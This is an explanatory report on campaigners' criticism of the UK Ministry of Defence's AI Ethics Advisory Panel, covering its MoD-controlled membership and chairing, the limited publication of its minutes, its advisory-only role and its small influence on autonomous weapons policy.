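# Civil-society criticism of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel

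## What was the panel, and who criticised it?

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel was a group of officials, military officers and outside experts that the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) set up in 2021 to advise it on the ethics of military AI. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, chiefly the group Drone Wars UK, have argued that the panel was too close to the MoD and too weak to restrain it. Their criticism has continued since the panel last met, in December 2025. In 2026 the MoD named the AI Expert Advisory Group as the panel's replacement, but the new group has not yet met.

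### Why the MoD wanted outside advice

Chris Moore-Bick, the MoD's head of defence science and technology policy, explained the panel's origins at its first meeting on 1 March 2021. A 2018 government review had identified the rapid growth of AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue for defence. The MoD then spent more than a year consulting over 120 people from over 80 organisations, which led to the panel. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show that Moore-Bick linked the work to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but said that the policy would apply to every possible use of AI in defence. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the MoD's most senior civil servant, chaired the meeting and told members that the panel should be a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny".

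The panel's terms of reference, dated April 2020, set out the Ministry of Defence's reasons for addressing the ethics of AI. The MoD wanted to guide innovation inside the department, demonstrate British values abroad, keep the trust of its industry partners and reflect the values of citizens. Much of this concerns reputation, and the MoD did not hide that. It later warned that if it failed to address the risks of AI, it could lose public consent and undermine its ability to operate.

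The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that worked on trustworthy uses of data, helped design the panel. CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) says that the consultation deliberately included people critical of defence. Three projects followed from the consultation: a set of ethical principles, a panel to supply external advice and scrutiny, and an effort to apply the principles to all of the MoD's AI.

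The panel had already met three times when the MoD announced its existence in June 2022, alongside two policy documents. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) set out how the department would adopt AI "at pace and scale". It also promised that the department would make itself "trusted" by the public for the safety of its systems and for lawful and ethical use. The companion policy statement, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), explained how the MoD meant to earn that trust. It contains the ethical principles, an annex on the panel and another on autonomous weapons. The panel's job was to advise the second permanent secretary, the civil servant responsible for AI policy across the department. According to the annex on the panel, its members had taken no part in creating policy on autonomous weapons or the department's policy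 on AI safety, which bears on most of the later dispute.

### The principles and the three tasks

The MoD published five ethical principles, which it applies to everything from weapons to office software:

- Human-centricity: the MoD must assess how a system affects people, for good and ill, over its whole life. "People" here includes the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: humans answer for what an AI system does, and the MoD must define clearly how they control it.
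- Understanding: those who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must act to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The principles do not change existing legal duties. They are also so general that a team building a target-recognition tool could not work out from them what to test or whom to ask for approval. The terms of reference allowed for this by making the principles only the first of three tasks on which the MoD wanted help. The other two were a framework for putting the principles into practice across defence, and governance and decision-making processes that would assure ethical outcomes.

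The MoD was responsible for all three tasks. The panel was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" while officials did the work, and it could not take decisions. Only the principles were finished when the panel became public. More detailed rules followed in 2024 in a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (JSP 936). The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the directive, the principles and the panel as parts of one approach to responsible AI.

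### Who sat on it

The Ministry of Defence listed 15 panel members as of January 2024. Six came from the department or the armed forces: the second permanent secretary, Paul Lincoln, as chair; the chief scientific adviser; two directors general; and two lieutenant generals. Four were academics, three worked in industry, and one, Richard Moyes, came from civil society. The remaining member, Merel Ekelhof, worked on AI at the US Department of Defense and attended in a personal capacity. Nine of the 15 therefore came from outside the MoD, but only Moyes represented a campaigning organisation.

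The balance had shifted slightly since June 2022, when the MoD also named 15 members, including five insiders and five academics. The academic missing from the later list is Dapo Akande, who directed the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict.

In evidence published by UK Parliament, Lincoln told a committee that he was responsible to ministers for carrying out the Defence AI Strategy. He therefore chaired the panel while also being in charge of delivering the programme it advised on.

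Four of the external members recur throughout the dispute:

- Richard Moyes is managing director and co-founder of Article 36, a UK non-profit that works on weapons law.
- Mariarosaria Taddeo is an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute. At the time of the list she also held an ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, in the name of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the MoD's research arm.
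- Peter Lee is professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth.
- Nick Colosimo was a global engineering fellow and technologist at BAE Systems, the UK's biggest arms company, and a visiting professor at Cranfield University. By the panel's eleventh meeting he was BAE's head of group science and technology.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that all four attended both the first and eleventh meetings, so the MoD heard from the same core of outsiders for almost five years.

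According to the minutes of the first meeting, officials brought a draft with five headings: humanity, accountability, explainability and understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Taddeo thought the humanity principle risky because nobody could disagree with it. Moyes and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs the consultancy DIEM Analytics, found it unclear and too close to existing law on armed conflict. Taddeo also wanted moral responsibility to underpin accountability. The published version replaced "humanity" with "human-centricity" and "accountability" with "responsibility". These changes fit the advice, but the MoD was consulting many other people at the time and could have heard the same from them.

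Panel member Moyes asked the MoD to separate accountability from control, and fellow member Ekelhof agreed that each deserved its own principle, but the final text keeps the two together under the principle of responsibility.

### The critics and what they want

Most of the critics came to the panel through a different subject, autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The UK has declined to adopt an official definition, and the wording greatly affects which weapons count. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to Parliament, gives a similarly broad definition and quotes an older one from MoD doctrine, since withdrawn, which required a "fully autonomous" weapon to understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. A missile that picks out its own target from a stored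 profile meets the broad definition but falls well short of the MoD's old one.

The MoD uses a test, which it calls context-appropriate human involvement, instead of a definition. The human role varies with the system and its use. It may mean supervision in real time, or only that someone set the limits within which the weapon operates. The MoD gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than any person could react. The department states that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Computer Weekly quoted Drone Wars UK as calling the MoD's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

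Drone Wars UK made most of the criticism of the panel itself. The group, founded in 2010 and directed by Chris Cole, researches and campaigns on drones and other military technologies. It wants treaties, international norms and unilateral controls to prevent the development of autonomous weapons. Its *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022) criticised both June 2022 documents. The group suspected that the MoD saw ethics as a formality it had now completed, and would use its principles as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" whenever someone challenged its use of AI.

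Drone Wars UK (2023) examined the panel most closely the following August, when it published the terms of reference and the papers of the first five meetings, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. It criticised the MoD much more than the panel's members, whose comments on the draft principles it found constructive and mostly in line with its own views. It attributed the slow progress since then to the MoD.

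The group's demands have grown since. Drone Wars UK's autumn 2026 post *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* discusses a US missile strike that killed at least 157 people, most of them children, at an Iranian primary school. It concludes that the rush to use AI in warfare "has to be resisted" and dismisses the idea that military AI can be made ethical. The MoD could meet some of the group's demands for the panel immediately, such as the call for more openness. But a better ethics panel would still be a panel for adopting military AI responsibly, which Drone Wars UK now doubts is possible.

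The other critics mostly objected to the policy on which the panel advised. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over the rest. Its UK members press the British government to support such a treaty. Article 36 and Amnesty International both belong to the coalition, so the critics overlap.

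Article 36 wants such a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The organisation shares its name with the article of the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol that requires states to check the legality of new weapons, but it has no part in those checks, which officials call "Article 36 reviews". Amnesty UK supports a treaty on human rights grounds and is concerned about policing as well as war. Its senior campaigner Verity Coyle appeared before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in spring 2023, at the same session as Taddeo (Drone Wars UK, *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*, 2023).

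Action on Armed Violence, a charity that records the harm explosive weapons do to civilians, joined the criticism later. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) objected to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards as the MoD speeds up its use of AI. A few weeks later, in *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) discussed plans for autonomous targeting and criticised the MoD for failing to record civilian harm, a concern that follows from the charity's own work. Unless the MoD counts civilian deaths, nobody can tell whether AI targeting kills more civilians.

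The panel's members and its critics overlapped. Moyes ran an organisation that was campaigning for international limits on autonomous weapons, and for the whole life of the panel he also advised the MoD, whose policy those limits would bind. At the first meeting he asked the MoD to make clear where its principles referred to weapons and where to more general uses. He also warned it against assuming that lower ethical standards would bring military advantage. Taddeo is not a campaigner and has received research funding from the MoD's laboratory, but she told the Lords committee that "more should be done".

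The critics complain that the MoD controlled the panel and kept its work from the public. They also say that the panel could only advise, so it could not stop a project or policy it thought unethical, and that it had little influence on policy towards autonomous weapons, the subject that had led most of them to take an interest in the panel.

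## Who controlled the panel, and what could the public see of its work?

The complaint about control is easy to check, because the MoD wrote the panel's rules down. It kept nearly every procedural power for itself.

### The rules on control

Under the Ministry of Defence's terms of reference, the permanent secretary convened and chaired the panel and led its discussions. The same official was responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics policy. The terms gave the panel no right to report to ministers itself, so if members objected to a policy, it was up to the chair whether and how to tell the minister. The second permanent secretary, also an MoD official, later took over as chair, which did not change this arrangement.

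Membership was by invitation only. The terms list the fields that members should come from, including human rights, but set no selection procedure or fixed length of service. The MoD could therefore choose which critics sat on the panel. It could also drop a critic by not inviting them back, though it never did this to Moyes, the panel's only campaigner.

The panel's secretariat was the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team inside the MoD. It briefed the members, supplied their evidence and kept the minutes. According to the MoD's minutes of the first meeting, it had also drafted the ethical principles that the panel discussed. This combination of roles probably mattered more than who chaired the panel. The MoD expected members to spend about two hours a quarter in meetings and occasionally comment on drafts, which left them too little time to gather much independent evidence.

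Members were guaranteed the agenda and papers only 48 hours before a formal meeting, though the MoD may often have sent them earlier. Two days is not long to read a draft policy properly, and members could not show it to a colleague without the MoD's authorisation.

The terms contain no rule on who sets the agenda. Moore-Bick told members at the first meeting that they were welcome to bring topics, and some later did. In April 2023 Taddeo presented a method for interpreting the ethical principles, and in January 2024 Lee presented a research project on drones that help medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. So members could get a subject discussed, but only if the MoD agreed.

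Members also had to disclose conflicts of interest before taking part, and the permanent secretary decided whether a conflict disqualified anyone. The obvious conflicts on a panel like this involve MoD research grants to academics and MoD contracts with members' employers, so the department would be judging conflicts created by its own funding.

### A government panel with an outside chair

The MoD could have arranged this differently. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has its own advisory panel on responsible AI, and sets out the panel's terms in *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025). An outside member chairs the panel, convenes its full meetings and directs their agendas. The panel draws up its own work programme, although it must discuss this with a senior official and the minister. It must also give the minister a written report at the end of its first year.

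The Government Digital Service's panel follows a fairly conventional model, in which the government invites the members, ministers attend, and the advice is not binding. But its membership page, *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, lists an independent chair, Jeni Tennison of the organisation Connected by Data, and 14 other external members, including Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist who also sat on the MoD's panel. A week after the second meeting, Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, wrote about the panel on a government blog under her own name, something external members of the MoD's panel were not free to do.

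Defence has more secrets than most of government, but that does not seem to explain the difference. The MoD panel's minutes for January 2024 are marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE", and the Government Digital Service's panel can review projects marked up to that level, so an outside chair could have run a meeting like that one. The better argument for an MoD chair is that the official in charge of the policy hears the criticism in person and cannot later claim not to have heard it.

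### What the MoD promised to disclose

In the terms of reference, the MoD promised to publish the members' names and conflicts of interest. It would keep minutes but not publish them, though anyone could request them under freedom of information law. External members could talk about military AI in general terms, but could not reveal details of the panel's discussions beyond what the MoD had already made public.

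Under that last rule, a member whose advice the MoD had ignored could not tell anyone, while the MoD could cite the panel whenever it liked. On its web page for the panel, the ministry says members' expertise "underpinned" the ethical principles.

The MoD does not seem to have published the register of interests that the panel's terms of reference promised. Its membership list from January 2024 gives jobs and affiliations, but no grants, consultancies or shareholdings. The description of the panel's web page mentions terms of reference, membership and minutes, but no register. One could exist elsewhere, though the terms promised it "alongside other information about the Panel". The list does show Colosimo's job at BAE Systems and Taddeo's fellowship from Dstl, the MoD's research laboratory, but not whether the MoD funded the research of any other academic on it.

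### Lord Browne's questions

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked about the panel when Taddeo appeared before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 27 April 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He asked how people qualified for the panel, whether anyone had asked Taddeo about her interests, and whether the members included academics with research money from the MoD or the government. He also asked "Where is the transparency?" and said he had no idea how often the panel had met because he could find nothing about what members had said at its meetings.

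Taddeo replied that she had a "clear, but not secret, conflict of interest", because Dstl funded part of her research. She said she had played no part in selecting members and thought the MoD should answer Browne's questions. She did not tell him whether the MoD had ever asked about her interests. She agreed with him that the panel could be more transparent about its processes, notes and records, and said "this is mentioned whenever we meet". Amnesty's Coyle had no information on what the panel had discussed or planned to do.

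In its account of the session, Drone Wars UK mentioned Taddeo's MoD funding to show that people close to the MoD shared the campaigners' concerns. This was reasonable, because a researcher with an MoD grant has some reason to go easy on the MoD, which makes her criticism more credible. That incentive also gives slightly less weight to her praise of the panel. She told the committee that the MoD had set it up in good faith and that members' autonomy was guaranteed.

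She also defended including a mixture of interests, arguing that where legitimate interests conflict, a panel needs to represent all of them, provided they are balanced. Without specialists, defence organisations tend to reduce ethics to safety or security, or leave it to practitioners who may not understand the trade-offs. The pool of specialists is also small. The other academic at the session, Alexander Blanchard, also held a Dstl fellowship, and he later spoke to the panel as a guest at its Ministry of Defence meeting in December 2025. A ban on experts with MoD funding would have kept both of them off the panel. These are good reasons to invite funded experts, but they don't justify leaving the funding unpublished, which the MoD could easily have corrected.

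### The freedom of information release

Drone Wars UK asked for the panel's papers and learned more than Lord Browne had. The six documents it published in August 2023 included minutes of three meetings in 2021, a record of decisions from July 2022 and a readout of the April 2023 meeting.

Outsiders could now see what the panel had talked about. At its second meeting, members discussed "potential constraints for Defence" that might follow from adopting the ethical principles. In October 2021 they considered whether an independent board should check AI inside the MoD. In July 2022 one attendee argued that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles that never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless.

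The MoD had blacked out a good deal, including part of the July 2022 discussion of how to implement the principles. From the April 2023 readout it removed details of its own draft paper on implementation and of Taddeo's presentation, along with much of the panel's feedback. An outsider would most need these passages to judge whether the principles were changing anything. The MoD later published the readout on the government's website as *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023), and in that copy even the title of the draft paper is blacked out.

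Drone Wars UK blamed a "deeply ingrained culture of secrecy" and accused officials of paying lip service to transparency without understanding it. It quoted the MoD's own pledge that its processes for ensuring good outcomes "should be as transparent as possible". The MoD's practice was inconsistent with that pledge, but six documents cannot prove much about a culture. The MoD had also followed its own rule on minutes, which was to consider requests for them rather than publish them. That rule puts the work on outsiders, who have to know that a meeting took place before they can ask about it. Panel members had been calling for more openness since at least 2021, but the MoD had not changed the rule.

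### How the minutes came to be public

A few weeks after the release, on 7 September 2023, the Lords committee questioned Paul Lincoln, the panel's chair, and James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Lord Clement-Jones pressed them on whether the MoD had ethical rules specific to AI. Cartlidge cited the panel and remarked that its chairman was sitting next to him, "which is very handy", which illustrated the critics' point about the panel's independence.

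Clement-Jones later asked about the panel's members, its processes, how often it met and how issues came to it. Lincoln answered that the panel had met five times and would meet again the following week. He said the MoD had created it on its own initiative and had included critics of government policy for balance. He did not explain how issues came to the panel or mention the minutes that Drone Wars UK had just put online. The committee's chair asked for the details in writing.

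Eight days later Lincoln told the panel that the MoD wanted to publish the panel's minutes and was considering an annual transparency report. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023), the meeting agreed that the MoD would publish the minutes of future meetings and work towards the report. In November the minister followed up with a letter telling the Lords committee that the MoD was also exploring whether to publish the panel's terms of reference and membership (Cartlidge, 2023, *Letter from James Cartlidge MP Minister of State for Defence Procurement*).

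The government had described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee reported on 1 December that "we have not found this yet to be the case". It recommended that the MoD publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. It also wanted the panel to have a wider remit. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee saw "no sign of a move towards democratisation of this debate". The MoD's minutes show that when the panel discussed the report in January 2024, those present found the focus on transparency helpful and wanted the MoD to publish as much as it could.

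The government formally responded in February in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the panel's terms of reference, its membership and the minutes of its first six meetings "shortly". It did not mention agendas, and it was still examining options for transparency reports. It called the panel "independent" one paragraph before naming the MoD official who chaired it. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen, though the MoD had given way on the minutes.

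It published them at some point in the next seven months. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), the chair gave an assurance that the MoD, having published earlier minutes, would continue to do so "as a matter of routine". The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) contain the same assurance, and the MoD has since published the minutes of the December 2025 meeting too. The terms of reference it put online still contain the rule against publishing minutes.

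It is unclear who deserves credit for the MoD's promise to release minutes. Drone Wars UK had published the papers a month earlier, and there was less point in withholding them once they were online. But the Lords inquiry was also under way, and panel members had been asking for publication since before the inquiry began or the papers appeared. The minutes of the September 2023 meeting record that Lincoln mentioned the inquiry and growing interest in the panel, but they contain no reference to Drone Wars UK. The Lords committee's formal recommendation cannot have prompted the promise, because it came more than two months later, though it may well have made the promise harder to abandon.

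### What the minutes leave out

The published minutes of the first meeting identify most speakers by initials, but some remarks are blacked out, including two complete contributions from Colosimo. The minutes of September 2023 and January 2024 have no redactions in the discussion, but they rarely attribute a view to anyone. Anonymity may help people speak frankly, but it makes the record much less useful for a panel that mixes officials, a BAE engineer and a campaigner.

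The minutes from January 2024 record a remark that the Lords committee's message, "proceed with caution", mirrored the MoD's own approach to AI, but they do not identify the speaker. It was not Moyes, who was absent that day, but the minutes give no other clue. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the remark came from an outside ethicist, which would make it a considerable endorsement, or from a general, in which case it would mean very little. In April 2023, Lee had said that if the panel ever wrote an annual report, it should include challenging voices, because a less uniform report would be more credible. The chair agreed, but the panel's web page does not mention any such report.

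The minutes also do not include the papers that members discussed. The draft principles from the first meeting are missing, for instance, so readers can only guess how much of the wording the MoD changed in response to members' comments.

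## Could the panel change policy on autonomous weapons?

Critics had two separate reasons to think that the panel had little power over policy on autonomous weapons. It could only advise, and the MoD made that policy largely without it. The MoD was open about the panel's advisory role. It is less clear why the panel had so small a part in weapons policy, since the MoD's rules did not stop it from considering weapons.

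### Advice without a veto

Under the Ministry of Defence's terms of reference, the panel would "not have decision-making authorities, nor be a formal board". *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* described it as an informal advisory board to the second permanent secretary. Neither document obliged him to respond to the panel's advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

Drone Wars UK objected that decisions on ethics would therefore fall to "the same people who are responsible for winning battles". The worry is that a department that badly wants a weapon will tend to conclude that it is ethical. This problem extends beyond AI, since the MoD also reviews the legality of its own new weapons.

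Taddeo's evidence to the Lords committee in April 2023 made the panel sound even weaker. She said that members had so far only received drafts, such as the ethical principles, and given feedback. Drone Wars UK reported her remark that in an hour and a half the assembled experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She wanted a second body, held to high standards of transparency and accountability, to lead or oversee putting the principles into practice. It would have "a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations".

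This probably did not surprise the MoD. Eight days earlier, according to the MoD's readout, Taddeo had presented Dstl-commissioned research to the panel. In January 2024 Moore-Bick described a presentation by Taddeo, probably the same one, about an ethics board with more decision-making power than the panel. According to the MoD's minutes, such a board could consider how fully a particular use of AI had to meet the ethical requirements, given the size of the risk. Moore-Bick called this a useful vision and said the MoD was considering what to learn from it. The panel never gained such powers, and the MoD's web page still describes it as an advisory body.

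There is a decent case for giving the panel no power over military operations. Commanders answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament, whereas the panel's external members were invited by the MoD and could be dropped by it. If they could veto an operation, a minister could blame them for the consequences. A panel that met every few months could not have ruled on most operations in time anyway. But Taddeo had suggested "veto or review", and the case against review is much weaker, because a body that examined operations afterwards would take no decisions away from commanders.

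Members mostly preferred to stay advisory. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) reports a broad consensus that July for remaining a "community of expertise", which would protect members' independence and allow open discussion. Advisers who share in decisions have a reason to defend them. Lee said in April 2023 that members should not have to answer for the department's actions.

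The July 2022 record also contains a weaker argument against giving members formal policy-making powers, which is that they would then have to declare interests in companies. Members already had to disclose conflicts of interest, although according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes for May 2024, the panel's secretariat was still planning to compile these disclosures.

The MoD could also have given the panel more weight without giving it a veto, for example by promising to publish a reply to its advice. Ministers would have stayed accountable, members would have stayed independent, and outsiders could have seen which advice the MoD rejected.

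### What the panel discussed about weapons

Under its terms of reference, the panel could advise on "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" relevant to ethical AI in defence, and weapons were not excluded. They came up at the first meeting. According to the Ministry of Defence (MoD) minutes, Lovegrove, who chaired the meeting, wanted a clear taxonomy of where the principles affected systems with "kinetic effect", which in practice mostly means weapons. Ekelhof wanted the MoD to state that the principles also covered fields such as healthcare and logistics, so that autonomous weapons would not dominate the debate.

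In July 2022, about three weeks after the MoD published its policy, members discussed the ministry's move to "context-appropriate human involvement" and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. One member thought the UK's position was cautious and therefore not world-leading. Moyes argued that leading on norms could give the UK a geopolitical advantage and would also give industry more certainty. Moyes added that if the UK talked about norms without acting, it would be exposed to processes that other states developed.

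The UN talks came up again in September 2023, under any other business. Members noted that several countries and other parties wanted the UN Secretary-General to seek states' views on regulating autonomous weapons. The MoD replied that the UK was participating actively in the existing talks. The MoD's minutes record no advice from members on what the UK should argue for in those talks.

The panel came closest to the critics' concerns in December 2025, when Blanchard spoke about AI that supports targeting decisions. Such systems process information for a person, who then decides whether to use force. Blanchard pointed out that a false output, such as one that mistakes a civilian for a combatant, does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. He therefore thought safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system.

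The discussion that followed went further. The Ministry of Defence's minutes record concerns that human judgement could become secondary if armed forces increasingly run legal and ethical checks through systems built around the needs of machines, and that AI used well before a targeting decision could influence it without anyone noticing. Someone suggested that future doctrine should cover how to track the many small steps that AI had informed. These are serious points, but none of the meeting's agreed actions dealt specifically with targeting. The actions were to share a conference speech, plan more meetings and send further thoughts on the MoD's policy narrative.

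The MoD also kept the panel's advice fairly general. It asked about principles, processes and frameworks, not about whether a particular weapon should enter service or whether a strike had been ethical. In September 2023 members considered three real projects, but these concerned surveillance and reconnaissance, command and control, and predicting when service personnel would redeploy. In May 2024 the MoD asked how to adapt its process for urgent purchases that included AI. One reply was that it would be "questionable" to trade robustness and reliability for speed. This advice could affect a weapon that the MoD bought urgently, but only through the purchasing rules.

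### The annex on autonomous weapons

Officials told the panel in October 2021 that public and parliamentary interest in autonomous weapons was growing. They left the meeting tasked with reviewing what the coming policy document would contain on the subject. The Ministry of Defence's minutes do not record who asked for this, and the ministry has blacked out one of the points members discussed beforehand. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published eight months later, included an annex on autonomous weapons. The panel might have influenced the decision to include it, but the document states that the panel was not involved in creating the policy.

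That disclaimer was also useful to members, who had stressed in October 2021 that it was important to be transparent about the panel's role in making policy. Moyes had particular reason to welcome it, because his organisation was about to publish criticism of the annex.

The panel may have had some indirect influence. In the annex, the MoD opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", partly because they could not satisfy its ethical principles, which the panel had helped to shape. But the principles allow the level of human control to vary with the context and do not specify how much is enough.

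Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, an initial reaction from UK members of Stop Killer Robots in June 2022, criticised the MoD's policy but did not mention the panel. The campaigners welcomed the MoD's acceptance that there was a line machines should not cross, and its decision to drop its old definition of full autonomy. Their main complaint was that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything".

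The campaigners expected the policy to include human control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, and human understanding of what will trigger it to apply force. They also wanted to know whether the MoD thought it acceptable for a machine to identify people and automatically fire on them. They objected that the MoD had not consulted the public on this policy or the wider AI strategy, and that it saw no need for new international law.

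In the government's February 2024 reply to the Lords committee, the Ministry of Defence said that it does not commonly consult or poll the general public. It cited the panel as one of the forums through which it tried to understand different perspectives on autonomous weapons. The panel had discussed the UN talks by then, but it had played no part in creating the 2022 policy and its only campaigner was Moyes, so it was a poor substitute for public consultation.

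The government also explained that "context" included factors such as a system's purpose, its surroundings and the likely threats. It suggested that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a system in a complicated urban area. This explanation is sensible, but it sets no minimum level of human control. Someone had made a similar point at the panel's January meeting, a month earlier, calling for further work on what meaningful control looks like for different systems.

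### The Lords' recommendation and the government's answer

The Lords committee had recommended that the government adopt working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons, but the government refused. It argued that people often treated an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which it considered a threat to UK defence interests. It also thought that a definition based on what a weapon could do might include systems whose controls prevented them from acting autonomously.

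The concern that a definition could cover the wrong systems is reasonable, though better drafting might fix this. Avoiding a definition because it could help the case for a ban is a political choice. It also makes the policy harder to check, because the UK can say it has no "fully autonomous" weapons without deciding which weapons would count.

The committee also wanted more transparency, and it wanted the MoD to "immediately expand the remit" of the panel, which would then review how the ethical principles worked in armed conflict and advise on the ethics of developing and using AI in autonomous weapons. The government answered that the recommendation matched its own thinking and that both subjects were already within the terms of reference.

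The government was right that the wording permitted this work, but the Lords wanted the panel to do it, and permission did not put it on the agenda. The government could agree with the recommendation without promising to show the panel any weapons. It was still examining how far an independent group of experts could look at sensitive uses of AI. The later sessions on urgent purchases and targeting brought the panel somewhat closer to the subject of armed conflict.

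### UK policy by late 2026

Britain's diplomatic position seems to have changed little. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence preferred to build norms for the use of autonomous weapons, and in 2024 the government maintained that existing humanitarian law was an effective framework for regulating them. In its 2025 report on responsible AI, the ministry again spoke of advancing norms on how that law applies.

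In October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran answered for the Foreign Office (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She cited a UN resolution the UK had co-sponsored, talks on "practical risk-reduction measures", an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO. She did not mention a treaty or autonomous weapons.

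The MoD has meanwhile tried to adopt AI much faster. Its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to field and scale up AI across the front line. Changes of political leadership did not slow this down. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, while the post of defence secretary passed from John Healey to Dan Jarvis and then to Wes Streeting. By October the new government had "doubled down" on its AI ambitions, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). In November Overton raised concerns about human control in Britain's plans for autonomous targeting.

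### What the panel changed

The best evidence of the panel's influence is that members' comments changed the text of the ethical principles. Officials brought a new draft to the second meeting, on 26 March 2021, and the Ministry of Defence's minutes describe it as based on the panel's earlier feedback. By October they had made further "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments.

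Some of the panel's suggestions closely match the published version. At the second meeting, members discussed whether the humanity principle should cover wider issues such as environmental damage, and the final text mentions environmental impacts. They also discussed whether there might be an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI. The MoD wrote, more mildly, that there may be "a strong ethical case" for a system that leads to a more ethical outcome.

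Members had less success on weapons. The published principles do not distinguish weapons from more general uses, although Moyes and Lovegrove had both asked for something similar. The MoD dealt with autonomous weapons in the separate annex.

The panel had little success in speeding up the MoD's work. Laurence Lee, then the chair, told members in October 2021 that the work had to move from principles to implementation. In July 2022 Jaya-Ratnam observed that policy was "playing catch up to practice". Drone Wars UK complained of progress at a "snail's pace" in August 2023, when the MoD had still not published any rules for implementing the principles. The MoD issued these rules internally by May 2024 and publicly that November, as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The public release came 29 months after the MoD had published the principles and 44 months after the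 panel's first meeting.

Some delay was understandable because the directive covers everything from personnel software to weapons. But AI projects continued in the meantime, and the finished directive was still partly an aspiration. In its cover note, the MoD called it an "ideal end state" and said many of the supporting tools were still in development.

It is hard to tell how much of the directive came from the panel. Officials said they had revised the draft implementation paper of April 2023 after hearing from members, but the redactions hide what changed. By May 2024 the MoD was asking members how to apply the directive and did not want comments on the text.

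Under the directive, the organisation running a project can approve minor and moderate ethical risks. Major risks go to department-wide bodies, and severe or critical ones to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. This somewhat resembles Taddeo's idea of matching ethical requirements to risk, though ordinary risk management works in much the same way. The panel is not one of the approvers, but its usual chair had the final say on most severe and critical risks, so its advice could at least reach the person deciding those cases.

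The directive includes a weaker version of the independent board that members considered in October 2021. It recommends an "independent ethics assurance mechanism" for large or ethically risky projects but does not require one.

The directive also partly meets what the campaigners wanted in 2022. Teams must set out where humans are involved and who is accountable in every agreed context of use. They must also constrain how a system behaves. The MoD suggests limits on area and time, but leaves the actual limits to each project.

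### Whether principles should be obstacles

Drone Wars UK objected strongly to the remark that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles", which came from David Whetham, professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London. The official record gives the remark only one line, and he may have meant that the principles should not stop projects, or only that military staff would ignore principles they regarded as a nuisance. Others at the same meeting thought operators needed guidance on "red lines", so the panel seems to have wanted the principles to set some limits.

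The MoD prefers to present ethics as helpful. Its cover note to the directive rejected the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation, and the minutes for December 2025 describe ethics as "an enabler". But under the directive, the MoD must halt the development or use of any system that presents unacceptable ethical risks until it can manage them. The minutes of the panel's first eight meetings mention no project that the MoD stopped for this reason, although the blacked-out passages might.

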